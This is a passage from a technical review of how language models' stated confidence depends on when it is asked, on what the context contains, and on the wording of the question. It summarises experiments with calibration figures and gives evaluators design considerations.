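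Some models seem to do this without any such training. *ADVICE* (Seo et al., 2025) found that a model's stated confidence may not depend on the answer it just gave. Such a report is in effect a before-answer estimate, even though the model makes it later. With the matched targets, CALIBER's smaller model did adjust its confidence based on its answers. On the tests outside mathematics, its confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points after right answers and fell by 3.6 after wrong ones.

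### What people know before and after answering

Psychologists also have to choose when to ask, and until recently they seldom compared the options within one task. Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, gave 97 volunteers 30 anagrams each. The volunteers had 20 seconds to work on each anagram, then saw a word for about a third of a second and had to say whether it was the solution. The wrong words were hard to reject because they differed from the solution by only one or two letters. One group rated their confidence after answering, on a four-point scale from "I am guessing" to "I am very confident". A second group rated it after seeing the word but before answering, and a third rated it before seeing the word.

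Confidence was related to accuracy in all three groups, but most strongly in the group that answered first. Each step up the confidence scale multiplied the odds of being right by about 1.9 in that group, about 1.5 for people who had seen the word but not yet answered, and 1.3 for people who had not seen it. The evidence that answering helps is weaker than it may appear, because the difference between people who had answered and those who had only seen the word was barely significant ($p$ = 0.046), and only on a one-sided test, which the researchers used because they had predicted the direction. The difference between people who had answered and those who had not seen the word was clearer ($p$ = 0.003), but the latter also had less information.

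Siedlecka and colleagues point out that people who had seen the word could have decided on their answer before giving the rating, so their ratings may not truly have come before the answer. If answering does help, it may be because people keep processing a problem while they respond, sometimes notice an error as they make it, and tend to be more confident in answers that came quickly. Someone who has yet to answer can't draw on any of this.

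Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition about the past and future*, studied what people's confidence depends on when they report it before or after answering. They showed people two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and asked which contained more. After each of 200 trials, participants gave the probability that they had been right, and before every fifth trial they also gave the probability that they would be right on that trial. The payment scheme made honest probabilities the most profitable. In the 39 people analysed, after-answer confidence depended strongly on the speed and accuracy of the decision just made, while before-answer confidence followed their confidence over a longer run of earlier trials. People who were more confident beforehand also tended to be more confident afterwards.

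The researchers had adjusted the difficulty so that each person got about 71% of answers right, and they kept it constant. The best strategy before answering was therefore to report the same figure every time, as Model A did. The participants also had to predict how they would do on a trial they had not yet seen, whereas a model asked before answering can normally see the question. The closest equivalent would be to ask a model how it expects to do on the next question of a test without showing it the question. In a new conversation, the model would have no earlier trials to base its estimate on unless the evaluator supplied them.

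### What models know before and after answering

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) is the widest comparison of timing in models. It tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models of roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters on nine datasets of factual, logical and mathematical questions. Each model first estimated its chance of solving a problem without attempting it, then answered, then estimated the probability that its answer was correct. Kale calls the first estimate a "feeling of knowing" and the second a "judgement of learning", both terms from memory research. In that field, a judgement of learning is a prediction that one will later recall something just studied, so "before-answer" and "after-answer" are clearer names.

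In mathematics, the average ECE of the two closed models fell from 0.29 before answering to 0.21 afterwards, and their AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. The averages hide a large difference between the models:

| Model and subject | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
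| Claude Sonnet 4.6, facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Nearly all of the gain in mathematical AUROC came from Claude, whose confidence before answering predicted which problems it would get right no better than chance. GPT-5.4 could already predict this fairly well and gained little from answering. Logic was the exception. The closed models' average AUROC there fell slightly, from 0.73 to about 0.70, entirely because Claude's fell.

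The open models improved less but more consistently. AUROC was higher after answering in all 15 comparisons (five models in three subjects), by 0.02 to 0.08. ECE was lower in 14 and unchanged in one. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the evidence for an improvement comes from their consistency. Even after answering, no open model had an ECE below 0.22 in any subject.

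The improvement may not be due entirely to timing, because the wording also changed. The before-answer prompt told the model to think briefly about the complexity of the problem, the number of steps and the ways it might fail, while the after-answer prompt did not. Being told to think about failure may well change the number a model reports, whenever it is asked.

A second paper, *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026), used more closely matched wording and tested the same two closed models in English and in Marathi, an Indian language. It probably isn't an independent replication, because 22 of the 24 ECE and AUROC figures for English agree to two decimal places, even though the two papers describe different sets of questions. Both exceptions are in logic. In the July paper, Claude's ECE in logic improved from 0.34 to 0.27 after answering, but in the October paper it worsened from 0.34 to 0.47.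 Claude's Brier score in the October paper also worsened, from 0.32 to 0.46, which fits the higher ECE. It is therefore unclear whether answering helped or harmed Claude's calibration in logic, although both papers report that its discrimination got worse.

Translating the English questions into Marathi changed ECE by at most about 0.05, in either direction. Kale also had native speakers write 201 questions about local events covered by Marathi news outlets, and both models did far worse on these. Timing also mattered more. GPT-5.4's ECE was 0.42 when it was asked for its confidence before answering and 0.29 when it was asked afterwards, and Claude's was 0.38 and 0.26. On English trivia, timing had made almost no difference to either model. One possible explanation is that the models' lack of local knowledge affected their stated confidence only once they had tried to answer. The local questions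 differ from the English ones in other ways too, so the results don't show that the local subject matter was the cause.

Models can remain confident in some kinds of wrong answer even after giving them. Kale had two people classify 200 wrong responses, and the models were most confident in those that contained invented facts or misused theorems. The models' average confidence in these was 0.84 before answering and still 0.76 afterwards.

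### Asking for an answer and a confidence together

Many evaluations ask for the answer and the confidence in a single reply. This takes one call instead of two, and Tian and colleagues found that ChatGPT was better calibrated on trivia questions when asked for both together than when asked separately. However, a joint request makes it unclear whether the model assessed its confidence before or after finding its answer. Even if it writes its confidence first, a reasoning model may have worked out its answer before it started the reply.

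*DARMOK* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a system that solved all seven puzzles of the 2026 *Times* Crossword Championship without an error. British cryptic clues hide a definition and a piece of wordplay inside a misleading sentence, and the system's prompts ask for an answer, an explanation of the wordplay and a confidence score. In one test, Chatterjee moved the answer and the confidence score ahead of the explanation. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on the clues that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 completed in both versions. If the models had been solving the clues as they wrote the explanation, accuracy should have fallen when the answer came first. Chatterjee concludes that most of the solving takes place in the models' reasoning, before the visible reply begins.

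For a reasoning model, therefore, the position of the confidence number in the reply does not reliably show how much of the problem the model had already worked through when it wrote the number. Finlay and colleagues deal with this by having the model write its first number before the reasoning starts. An evaluator who cannot control the reasoning can ask in a separate call, as Kale did, and instruct the model not to solve the problem. The model may still solve it first, just as Siedlecka's volunteers could have settled on an answer before rating their confidence.

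### Whether the request changes the answer

Asking for confidence might change the answer, an effect that psychologists call reactivity. With models, this can happen only if the request comes before the answer is complete. An evaluator can avoid it by asking in a later turn and keeping the original answer.

Chatterjee tested for reactivity by giving 463 clues from 16 crosswords to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, each with and without a request for confidence. On the 322 clues that Gemini completed both times, accuracy was the same. On the 365 that Claude completed both times, accuracy was 0.55 percentage points lower without the request, a difference well within chance ($p$ = 0.77). The answers themselves hardly changed either. Gemini gave the same answer both times on 98.4% of clues, and Claude on 95.9%. When Chatterjee ran the same prompt twice, the figures were 99.7% and 96.7%.

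This is good evidence against a large effect, but the test could easily have missed a small one. Both models were right on at least 95% of the clues they completed, so accuracy had little room to improve. The comparison also leaves out clues on which either version ran out of time, and those were probably the hardest.

Accuracy had much more room to change in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The researchers adjusted accuracy so that guessing would score 0 and a perfect record 1. Models trained to follow instructions averaged 0.367 when asked for their confidence and 0.370 when not asked. Base models averaged 0.405 or 0.413 when asked, depending on the prompt, and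 0.405 when not asked. None of these differences was significant.

In base models, average token confidence in the chosen option fell from 0.617 without a request for confidence to 0.569 under one prompt that included the request and 0.596 under the other. The request itself may not be the cause, because both prompts also included two worked examples with middling confidence scores of 4 to 6 out of 10, which could have lowered token confidence. Instruction-trained models, whose prompts had no worked examples, showed no significant shift. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who wants to compare stated confidence with token confidence in a base model should measure token confidence in a separate run, without the request.

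The anagram experiment gives some reason to think that being asked for a confidence rating disturbs people more easily than models. Volunteers who rated their confidence before seeing the word were right 66% of the time, compared with 70% for those who rated it last and 72% for those who rated it in between. Those who rated first had to keep the anagram in mind while giving the rating, whereas a model still has the whole question in its context. But the gap between rating first and rating last was no longer significant after Siedlecka and colleagues removed the people who scored below 60%. Every group gave ratings, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without being asked for one. Measuring reactivity requires that comparison, which the two model studies included.

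### Which timing suits which use

A system may have to decide before answering whether to send a question to a stronger model, search for documents, or allow more time for reasoning. Waiting for an answer would defeat much of the purpose, and Kale estimates that an after-answer report costs 2.3 to 2.5 times as much as a before-answer one, because the model has to produce the answer first. Before-answer confidence therefore suits these decisions, but only where it works. On factual questions, the closed models' before-answer reports were nearly as good as their after-answer ones. In mathematics, a router that relied on Claude Sonnet 4.6's before-answer confidence would have done no better than chance, although GPT-5.4's would have been useful. Both developers have since released stronger models, so anyone building such a system needs to test the model they intend to use on the kind of question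 it will face. With open models, a predictor that reads the model's internal activity can recover part of the after-answer advantage before the model answers.

Confidence reported after the answer is usually better for deciding whether to accept it. The answer already exists, so the only extra step is asking for confidence. After-answer confidence is also the only option when a system has to choose between several answers to the same question, because before-answer confidence is the same for all of them. It should not be the only safeguard, because the models remained so confident in facts they had invented.

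Asking for confidence both before and after the answer could in principle help a system decide what to do with a doubtful answer. If confidence was high before and low afterwards, the model has probably made a poor attempt at a question it can usually answer, and another attempt may be worthwhile. If confidence was low both times, trying again is less likely to help. Finlay and colleagues propose using the gap between the two numbers to diagnose individual answers. But in the 200 errors that Kale examined, the change in confidence did not reliably distinguish missing knowledge from invented facts or faulty reasoning ($p$ = 0.37).

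A safety evaluation should ask a model about its uncertainty at the point that fits the developer's claim. If the claim is that the model can tell which tasks are beyond it, the evaluation needs reports made before the answer, because the model is supposed to decline those tasks or ask for help before it acts. Testing the claim that a model recognises its own mistakes requires reports made after the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results in mathematics would support the second claim far better than the first.

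## Controlling what the model has already seen

A model's context is all the text it reads before it writes, including general instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and the question. An evaluator who asks for confidence after the answer must still decide what else to include in the context. It may show who gave the answer, a user's objections to it, other questions with their answers, or alternatives the model could have chosen. Only some of this text is evidence about whether the answer is right, and only that evidence should change the model's confidence.

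### Who gave the answer

Models are more confident in an answer that appears in their own turn than in the same answer from a user, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call ownership bias. In the six open models they tested, the gap for stated percentages averaged 0.181 but ranged from 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.354 for Qwen3 30B. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.2 also had a gap, of 0.076 for P(True), 0.112 for percentages and 0.222 for confidence expressed in words.

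The prompt's wording changed along with the answer's position. It asked about "your answer" when the answer was in the model's turn and "the answer" when it was in the user's turn. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of position and wording, and either might account for most of it.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for confidence. This cut average ECE from 0.288 to 0.190 for P(True), from 0.608 to 0.429 for confidence stated as a percentage, and from 0.501 to 0.240 for confidence stated in words. But their main test favors lower confidence. The models rated all four options of each multiple-choice question separately, and only one option was correct, so the ratings for a question should have added up to 100%. Depending on the type of report, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answer was in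 the model's turn, and between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's. With totals that high, taking ten points off every rating would also have improved calibration.

A model that knew nothing and gave every option 25% would have had a perfect ECE of zero on this test and a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. With answers in the user's turn, the average Brier scores were 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for words, so only words beat that baseline, and only slightly. Two Qwen3 models scored about 0.06 with words, so their reports clearly did separate right options from wrong ones. There is also some sign that moving answers to the user's turn lowered confidence where it should, because one group of wrong answers got ratings near zero there and up to 60% in the model's turn. But the study did not measure AUROC, which would have shown whether the models got better at telling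 right answers from wrong ones or just gave lower ratings overall.

In ordinary use, a model rates only the answer it chose. Three further tests come closer to this by giving a single answer to each question and no list of options. They use school mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions, and an open-ended version of the original test. Average ECE was still worse in the model's own turn, by 0.06 to 0.18 depending on the test and the type of report, so the three wrong options don't fully explain the benefit of the user's turn. But that benefit was close to zero for Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B on the mathematics problems, and using the user's turn would presumably make calibration worse for a model that was already underconfident.

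In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied answers that were certainly the model's own. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, which of two latitudes was correct for a given city, and then let it answer again. In one version the model could see its first answer, and in the other the researchers had replaced it with "xx". They measured token confidence in the first choice and rescaled it to match accuracy more closely.

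When the model could see its own earlier answer, its average confidence was 0.210 above the ideal, and it never changed that answer. When the answer was hidden, average confidence was within 0.001 of the ideal. Seeing the answer should not have changed the model's confidence, because the answer came from the same model and the same question and so added no information. A separate test showed that the model was not simply copying the answer it saw. The test asked an easy question, which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes displayed the wrong number as the model's own answer. The model rejected the wrong number 74.5% of the time, but changed a correct first answer only 8.8% of the time. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

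This experiment compared visible answers with hidden ones, so it does not directly test moving the answer to the user's turn. It does show that the inflation affects answers the model really gave. For a model known to be overconfident, putting the answer in the user's turn is reasonable to try, as long as the evaluator checks both calibration and discrimination on the model's actual answers.

### Pushback and advice

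Users often challenge an answer before they decide whether to trust it. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three open models factual questions, then replied with a message randomly chosen from a prepared set that tried to persuade the model to change its answer. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence before and after that message on three sets of questions.

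| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 → 0.42 | 0.15 → 0.32 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.44 → 0.58 | 0.20 → 0.35 | 0.34 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.26 → 0.31 | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.48 → 0.47 |

Calibration got worse in eight of the nine cases, though the decline was much smaller for Gemma. But the second figure in each cell describes the model's answer after the pushback, which often differed from its first. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, the model changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and it became more overconfident. On average, in 23.7% of the conversations where its token confidence rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Confidence after pushback is therefore a poor guide to whether the new answer is right. These figures do not show how much pushback changes confidence in a fixed answer.

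Kumaran and colleagues did measure that. In other versions of the latitude task, they told Gemma that another model, whose accuracy they gave as somewhere between 50% and 100%, had picked the same latitude or the other one. They then tracked confidence in Gemma's first choice, even when Gemma abandoned it. The other model was fictitious, but Gemma had no way of knowing this, so it should have treated the advice as evidence. Bayes' rule gives the right amount of movement. If initial confidence is $p$, and an adviser who is right with probability $a$ disagrees, the new confidence should be:

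$$p' = \frac{(1-a)\,p}{(1-a)\,p + a\,(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $a = 0.7$, confidence should fall by 0.17, to 0.63. When Gemma could not see its first answer, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes. In this example, a fall that large would leave confidence at about 0.37, so the model would switch answers. When the advice agreed with its first answer, the change in its confidence was nearly right, at 1.1 times the ideal.

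The same rule implies that a reasoner should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Advice that is right half the time is uninformative for a choice between two options, so it should almost never change the answer. But Gemma switched more than half the time after such advice unless its initial confidence was above 0.77. For an adviser with 70% accuracy, the switching point was 0.96 when it should have been 0.70.

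Showing Gemma its first answer masked much of this overreaction. After opposing advice, its confidence was 0.300 too low when the answer was hidden but only 0.086 too high when it was visible. The error was smaller with the answer visible because Gemma's bias toward its own answer offset its tendency to give opposing advice too much weight. An evaluator who tested only that version would conclude that Gemma was fairly well calibrated and miss both biases.

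Asking a model to think again gives it almost no new evidence, but can still change its answers. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked three models 187 questions about causation and then told them, "Please think again carefully." GPT-4o changed 17% of its answers, GPT-4-turbo 61% and Mistral Large 2 87%. Mistral's accuracy fell from 68% to 45%. When the researchers added that they always asked their model to double-check, the shares of changed answers fell to 4%, 50% and 71%, which suggests that the models had treated the plain request as a hint that they were wrong. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

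### Conversations that add little or nothing

A model's confidence should rise when a conversation supplies useful information and stay the same when it does not. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested this with guessing games that add hints about a secret city or object turn by turn. Four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, read the same recorded conversations. At a given point, the next turn was either a real hint or an exchange that added no information, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" with the answer "Yes."

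In the city game, a real hint raised P(True) by an average of 14.1 percentage points, and an empty turn raised it by 5.6. Almost all of the increase after empty turns came from Llama 3.1 8B, which rose by 11.8 points, and Qwen2.5 72B, which rose by 14.6. The other two models stayed level or fell. In the object game, empty turns lowered P(True) by an average of 3.9 points, so models do not simply become more confident as a conversation gets longer. Each model also made a new guess after each turn, so some of the movement may reflect changed guesses. Stated confidence mostly shifted less than P(True) after empty turns, but it did not follow the evidence well either. For example, Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence fell by 9.3 points after a real hint about the city.

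The researchers also proposed an alternative to P(True), in which the model judges whether the hints so far are sufficient to establish that its answer is the only correct one. A lucky guess can be correct without meeting this standard, for example when the hints would fit fifty cities. For Llama 3.1 70B in the city game, the new measure behaved roughly as one would want, falling from 0.14 to 0.03 after an empty turn and rising to 0.28 after a real hint. It was less reliable for Qwen2.5 72B in the same game, where it fell by 13.0 points after a real hint, slightly more than after an empty turn.

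Zhang, Yang and colleagues also compared the full dialogue with a single prompt that summarized the same hints. Accuracy hardly differed, but confidence did. In the city game, Llama 3.1 8B's P(True) fell from 0.81 to 0.52 with the summary, while the 70B version's stated confidence rose from 0.81 to 0.88. A summary may lose some details, but that can't easily explain why two models from the same family moved in opposite directions.

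Additional text can affect how confident a model is in its own unfinished reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) cut the last 64 tokens from a model's written reasoning, placed the result in different contexts, and asked the model for its confidence in the partial solution. On average, the model was less confident without additional context, and because the reasoning was identical, the difference came from the surrounding text.

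Feedback is harder to classify, because it tells a model something about its own ability. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) analyzed 72,000 ratings, on a six-point scale, of models' confidence in their judgments about the source of items from earlier in a conversation. Feedback cut the odds of a higher rating by 14%. A general drop like this might be justified, but feedback also reversed the link between confidence and accuracy. Ratings were 0.06 points higher for correct judgments than for incorrect ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with it. Both differences are so small that confidence was of no practical use for predicting accuracy in either condition.

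### Questions asked together and evidence in sequence

Putting twenty questions into one prompt is cheaper than opening twenty conversations. It also changes what the model has seen, because each answer becomes part of the context for the next. Let $D$ be the shared background, $x_1, \dots, x_m$ the questions and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ the answers. The model draws its answer to question $j$ from different distributions in the two designs:

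$$\text{separately: } P(y_j \mid x_j, D) \qquad\qquad \text{together: } P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1},\, x_1, \dots, x_m,\, D)$$

In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) compared these designs on a task where the right amount of uncertainty is known. They gave six models two points on a curve, told them what family of curve it belonged to, and asked for its height at other positions. Many curves pass through two points, so a model's predictions should be uncertain, and more so at some positions than at others. Lei and Cooper measured token confidence and how much the predictions varied across 50 repeats of each request, but did not ask the models to state their confidence.

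Predictions made together formed smoother curves, but more of them were incompatible with the given points and the stated family. A warning that many curves would fit widened the spread of predictions when the models answered separately, mainly where the points really did leave the answer open, but it had much less effect when they answered together. Answers given together could have high token confidence within one run and still vary from run to run, so a single run would overstate the model's certainty. Neighboring heights on a curve are related, so a model has good reason to consider one when predicting the next, but with twenty unrelated trivia questions, any influence of one answer on another would be an error. Whether stated confidence behaves the same way is an open question.

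The designs also led to different decisions. Lei and Cooper used the predictions to guide a search for good settings for a machine-learning program, and ran the search from ten different starting points. In the early stages, the search found good settings faster with separate predictions than with joint ones.

Evidence can arrive in different orders too. For a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the order makes no difference in the end, unless it is itself a clue:

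$$P(H \mid e_1, e_2) = P(H \mid e_2, e_1)$$

Lei and Cooper revealed the same points on a curve in random order, or with the most or least informative first. Token confidence tended to fall before it recovered, and it reached its lowest level earlier when the informative points came first. They argue that growing ambiguity cannot explain this dip, because each new point can only rule curves out. That is true, but a dip can still be reasonable, because someone who starts out sure of the wrong curve should become less sure when a point doesn't fit.

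Even after the models had seen all the points, their predictions depended on the order in which the points were shown. Lei and Cooper ran a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, on the same data, and its final predictions were the same whatever the order. The models' sensitivity to order resembles the question-order effects that pollsters found in people.

### Alternatives beside the answer

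People become less overconfident when they consider other possible answers before deciding. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested whether the same is true of nine language models. Each model answered factual questions first in its own words and then as multiple choice, with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones (distractors) in random order. On SimpleQA, a set of hard questions, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.450 to 0.037, and ECE also fell substantially for the other eight models.

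Most of this improvement came from the questions becoming easier. A model that knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, and one that half-remembers a name can recognize it in a list. GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 35% to 73% when it was given options. If GPT-4o mini is overconfident across the board, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, which is about 0.08 + 0.75 = 0.83 without options and 0.47 + 0.32 = 0.79 with them. The gap between its confidence and accuracy therefore shrank mostly because accuracy rose by 0.39, while confidence fell by only about 0.04.

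The models already did well on TriviaQA, so they had less room to improve. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 90% to 96%, but its ECE got slightly worse, rising from 0.071 to 0.083, and GPT-4-turbo's ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.048. Seven other models still improved. The options also sometimes misled models. With the options, GPT-4o got 137 SimpleQA questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them, and got 1,569 right that it had previously answered incorrectly.

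Offering options changes both the event the model is judging and the information it has, so we can't tell from Chhikara's results whether thinking about alternatives makes a model less overconfident. To find out, an evaluator would have to keep the answer fixed and ask the model how confident it is in that answer, with and without the alternatives in view. Kadavath and colleagues came close to this when they showed a model five sampled answers, but the model had generated those answers itself, and they did not always include the right one.

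### Whether one rating pulls the next

When people rate their confidence many times in a row, each rating tends to resemble the one before. Psychologists call this confidence leak. *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress*, a study of how a stress hormone affects people's judgment of their own performance, found it in both the hormone and placebo groups. An extra point of confidence on one trial was associated with about 0.09 extra points on the next in the hormone group and 0.15 in the placebo group. This correlation could also arise if people's alertness drifts over a session, making neighboring ratings similar without one influencing the other.

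In *Visual Confidence Depends on Serial Task Difficulty and Explicit Report of Confidence Judgments* (Law and Lee, 2019), people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and rated their confidence from one to four. They gave higher ratings to trials of medium difficulty after a run of easy trials than after a run of hard ones, although they were equally accurate. The effect was significantly weaker when they had judged the speed of the dots on the preceding trials instead of rating their confidence. Giving ratings therefore seems to contribute to the effect.

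No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether a language model's confidence rating shifts toward the one before it. The closest evidence is about quality scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note saying that the text was a revision and giving an earlier score, which was a random number below the acceptance threshold of 4. Seven of the eight models scored the texts lower with the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell most, by 0.71 points, and its acceptance rate dropped by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points, and Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed.

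In a closer analysis of selected cases, the presence of the note mattered much more than the size of the score in it. This suggests that the models weren't drawn towards the earlier number, because a 0.5 should then have had a much stronger effect than a 3.5. They may instead have inferred that a text that had once failed was probably weak, which would have been reasonable if the score had been real. A confidence rating for one question gives no reason for a similar inference about an unrelated question, so the effect may not extend to such ratings.

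Pawitan and Holmes found that giving a confidence rating can also affect a model's later behavior. When they asked for a confidence score before asking the models to double-check their answers, GPT-4-turbo changed 33% of its answers instead of 50%, and Mistral Large 2 changed 1% instead of 71%. Mistral had mostly given scores of 95 or more, which is consistent with how rarely it then changed its answers.

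An evaluator could easily test whether an earlier confidence rating affects a later one. They could write two versions of a short conversation in which the model has answered a question, rating its confidence at 20% in one and 95% in the other, then ask it to rate its confidence in a fixed answer to an unrelated question. Only the first rating would differ between the versions, and it should not affect the second. To rule out the kind of inference the quality scores allowed, the first question should come from a subject where the model's performance does not predict how well it will do on the second question.

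### Choosing a context

How an evaluator should handle a context effect depends on whether the context changed the event being assessed, the information available to the model, or only the conditions under which it reports its uncertainty. Several cases involve more than one of these changes.

| Change in the context | What it changes | What confidence should do |
|---|---|---|
| Answer moves from the model's turn to the user's | Reporting, if authorship is no clue to correctness | Stay the same |
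| Empty turn, or the same hints as a summary | Reporting | Stay the same |
| Same evidence in another order | Reporting, if the order is no clue | End at the same level |
| Unrelated questions or ratings come first | Reporting | Stay the same |
| New hint, or advice from a source of known accuracy | Information | Move as far as the evidence warrants |
| User objects without giving a reason | Information, but very little | Barely move |
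| Model answers again after pushback | Event, and sometimes information | Match the accuracy of the new answer |
| Model chooses from a list of options | Event and information | Match the new, usually higher accuracy |

A fresh context is the best default for comparing models or wordings. The evaluator opens a new conversation for each question, copies in the question and the answer, and asks how confident the model is in the answer, so earlier questions and ratings cannot interfere. Removing them is safer than telling the model to ignore them. In the case where Kapetanovic and colleagues tried it, warning the model to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the overall shift, and neither did asking it to reason step by step.

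Even in a fresh context, the prompt has to attribute the answer to someone. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* puts the answer in the user's message but labels it "Your previous answer", which might bring back the inflation that moving the answer was supposed to remove. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed the turn and the wording together, so their results can't show whether it does. An evaluator who uses a label should also try the prompt without it.

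A fixed history is better when the claim is about a conversation, such as the claim that a medical assistant becomes less sure when a patient's symptoms stop fitting the diagnosis. The evaluator records one conversation and replays it word for word, changing only the turn under study, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues did with their empty hints. If the model wrote a new history on every run, differences in its earlier answers would be mixed up with the effect of that turn. But a recorded history may contain answers the tested model would never have given.

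When questions or documents have to share a context, because of cost or because the product works that way, the evaluator should randomize their order for each run and record each item's position. Randomizing stops any one item from always getting a favorable position, but it doesn't remove the effect of position. If confidence is inflated on early questions and deflated on late ones, the errors will cancel out in the average, so the evaluator should compare confidence with accuracy at each position.

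## Wording the confidence question

After choosing a moment and a context, the evaluator can vary the wording of the confidence question in four ways. A paraphrase asks for the same quantity in other words, while reversed framing asks for the chance that the answer is wrong. A tone cue adds praise, criticism or chatter. An added instruction tells the model how to report, for instance by urging caution, stating a penalty for errors or showing an example score. The table gives sample prompts for the subtraction problem used earlier.

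| Wording | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| Plain | What is the probability that 897 is correct? Reply with a number from 0 to 1. |
| Paraphrase | How likely is it that 897 is correct? Reply with a number from 0 to 1. |
| Reversed framing | What is the probability that 897 is wrong? Reply with a number from 0 to 1. |
| Tone cue | You did a wonderful job last time. What is the probability that 897 is correct? |
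| Caution | Take care not to overstate your confidence. What is the probability that 897 is correct? |
| Stated penalty | A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. What is the probability that 897 is correct? |
| Example score | Example: "12 × 12 = 144. Probability: 0.6." What is the probability that 897 is correct? |

None of these changes affects whether 952 – 55 is 897, so an ideal reporter's probabilities would all match once the evaluator subtracted the reversed figure from one.

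### Paraphrase and reversed framing

Some wordings that look equivalent refer to different quantities. In experiments from August 2026 reported in *Look It Up*, Kale asked models for a confidence between 0 and 1, where 0 meant "completely uncertain". Someone with no idea about a true/false question would literally answer 0 on this scale, but 0.5 on a probability scale, because a guess has a 50% chance of being right. If certainty rises linearly from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for a sure answer, a probability of 0.9 on such a question corresponds to a certainty of 0.8. A model that gives different numbers for "certainty" and "probability" may just be following the wording closely. Asking for the probability that the answer is correct avoids the ambiguity.

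Kale also tested whether the wording mattered by telling models either to rate their confidence in their answer or to accompany the answer with a confidence score, using 100 factual questions. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, or 0.84 and 0.86 when the models could search the web. Kale treats this as reassuring, but correlations of this size leave roughly a quarter of the variation in one set unexplained by the other, even though the two requests are almost the same. The models gave the answer and the confidence together, so the change in wording may also have changed some answers, a problem that Kim and Kang say studies of prompt wording usually have. Kale did not report whether either wording produced higher scores on average.

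Xia and colleagues varied the confidence question more widely, after the model had already answered. Three of their seven prompts asked for a "probability" on different numeric ranges, two replaced that word with "confidence" or "certainty", and two asked the model to pick a verbal label. For each answer they took the standard deviation of the seven scores, $\text{SD}_i$, and defined robustness over $N$ answers as:

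$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{SD}_i$$

Robustness was 0.913 when the confidence question changed and 0.986 when only the instruction to answer changed. A robustness of 0.913 means an average standard deviation of 0.087. The standard deviation of a set of scores is at most half its range, so the highest and lowest of the seven reports on an answer were at least 0.17 apart on average. Changing the instruction to answer had less effect, probably because the answer usually stayed the same and the model then received an almost identical confidence question.

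The 0.913 figure overstates the effect of paraphrase because it also includes changes of range and verbal labels. Even the published "certainty" prompt asks for a number between 0 and 10, while the "confidence" prompt asks for one between 0 and 1. Among selected models examined more closely, confidence reports from the numeric prompts agreed more with each other than with those from the verbal prompts, and models of up to 32 billion parameters were the least consistent.

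Meyer and colleagues ran the cleanest test, because they kept all 99 answers fixed. Paraphrasing the confidence question changed DeepSeek Flash's scores by 0.084 on average and moved nine answers across the 0.8 threshold. It changed Claude Sonnet 5's scores by 0.053 and moved four answers across. Reversing the framing had a smaller effect than the paraphrase on DeepSeek but a larger one on Claude. The paraphrase also specified a scale from 0 to 100, which may account for part of its effect.

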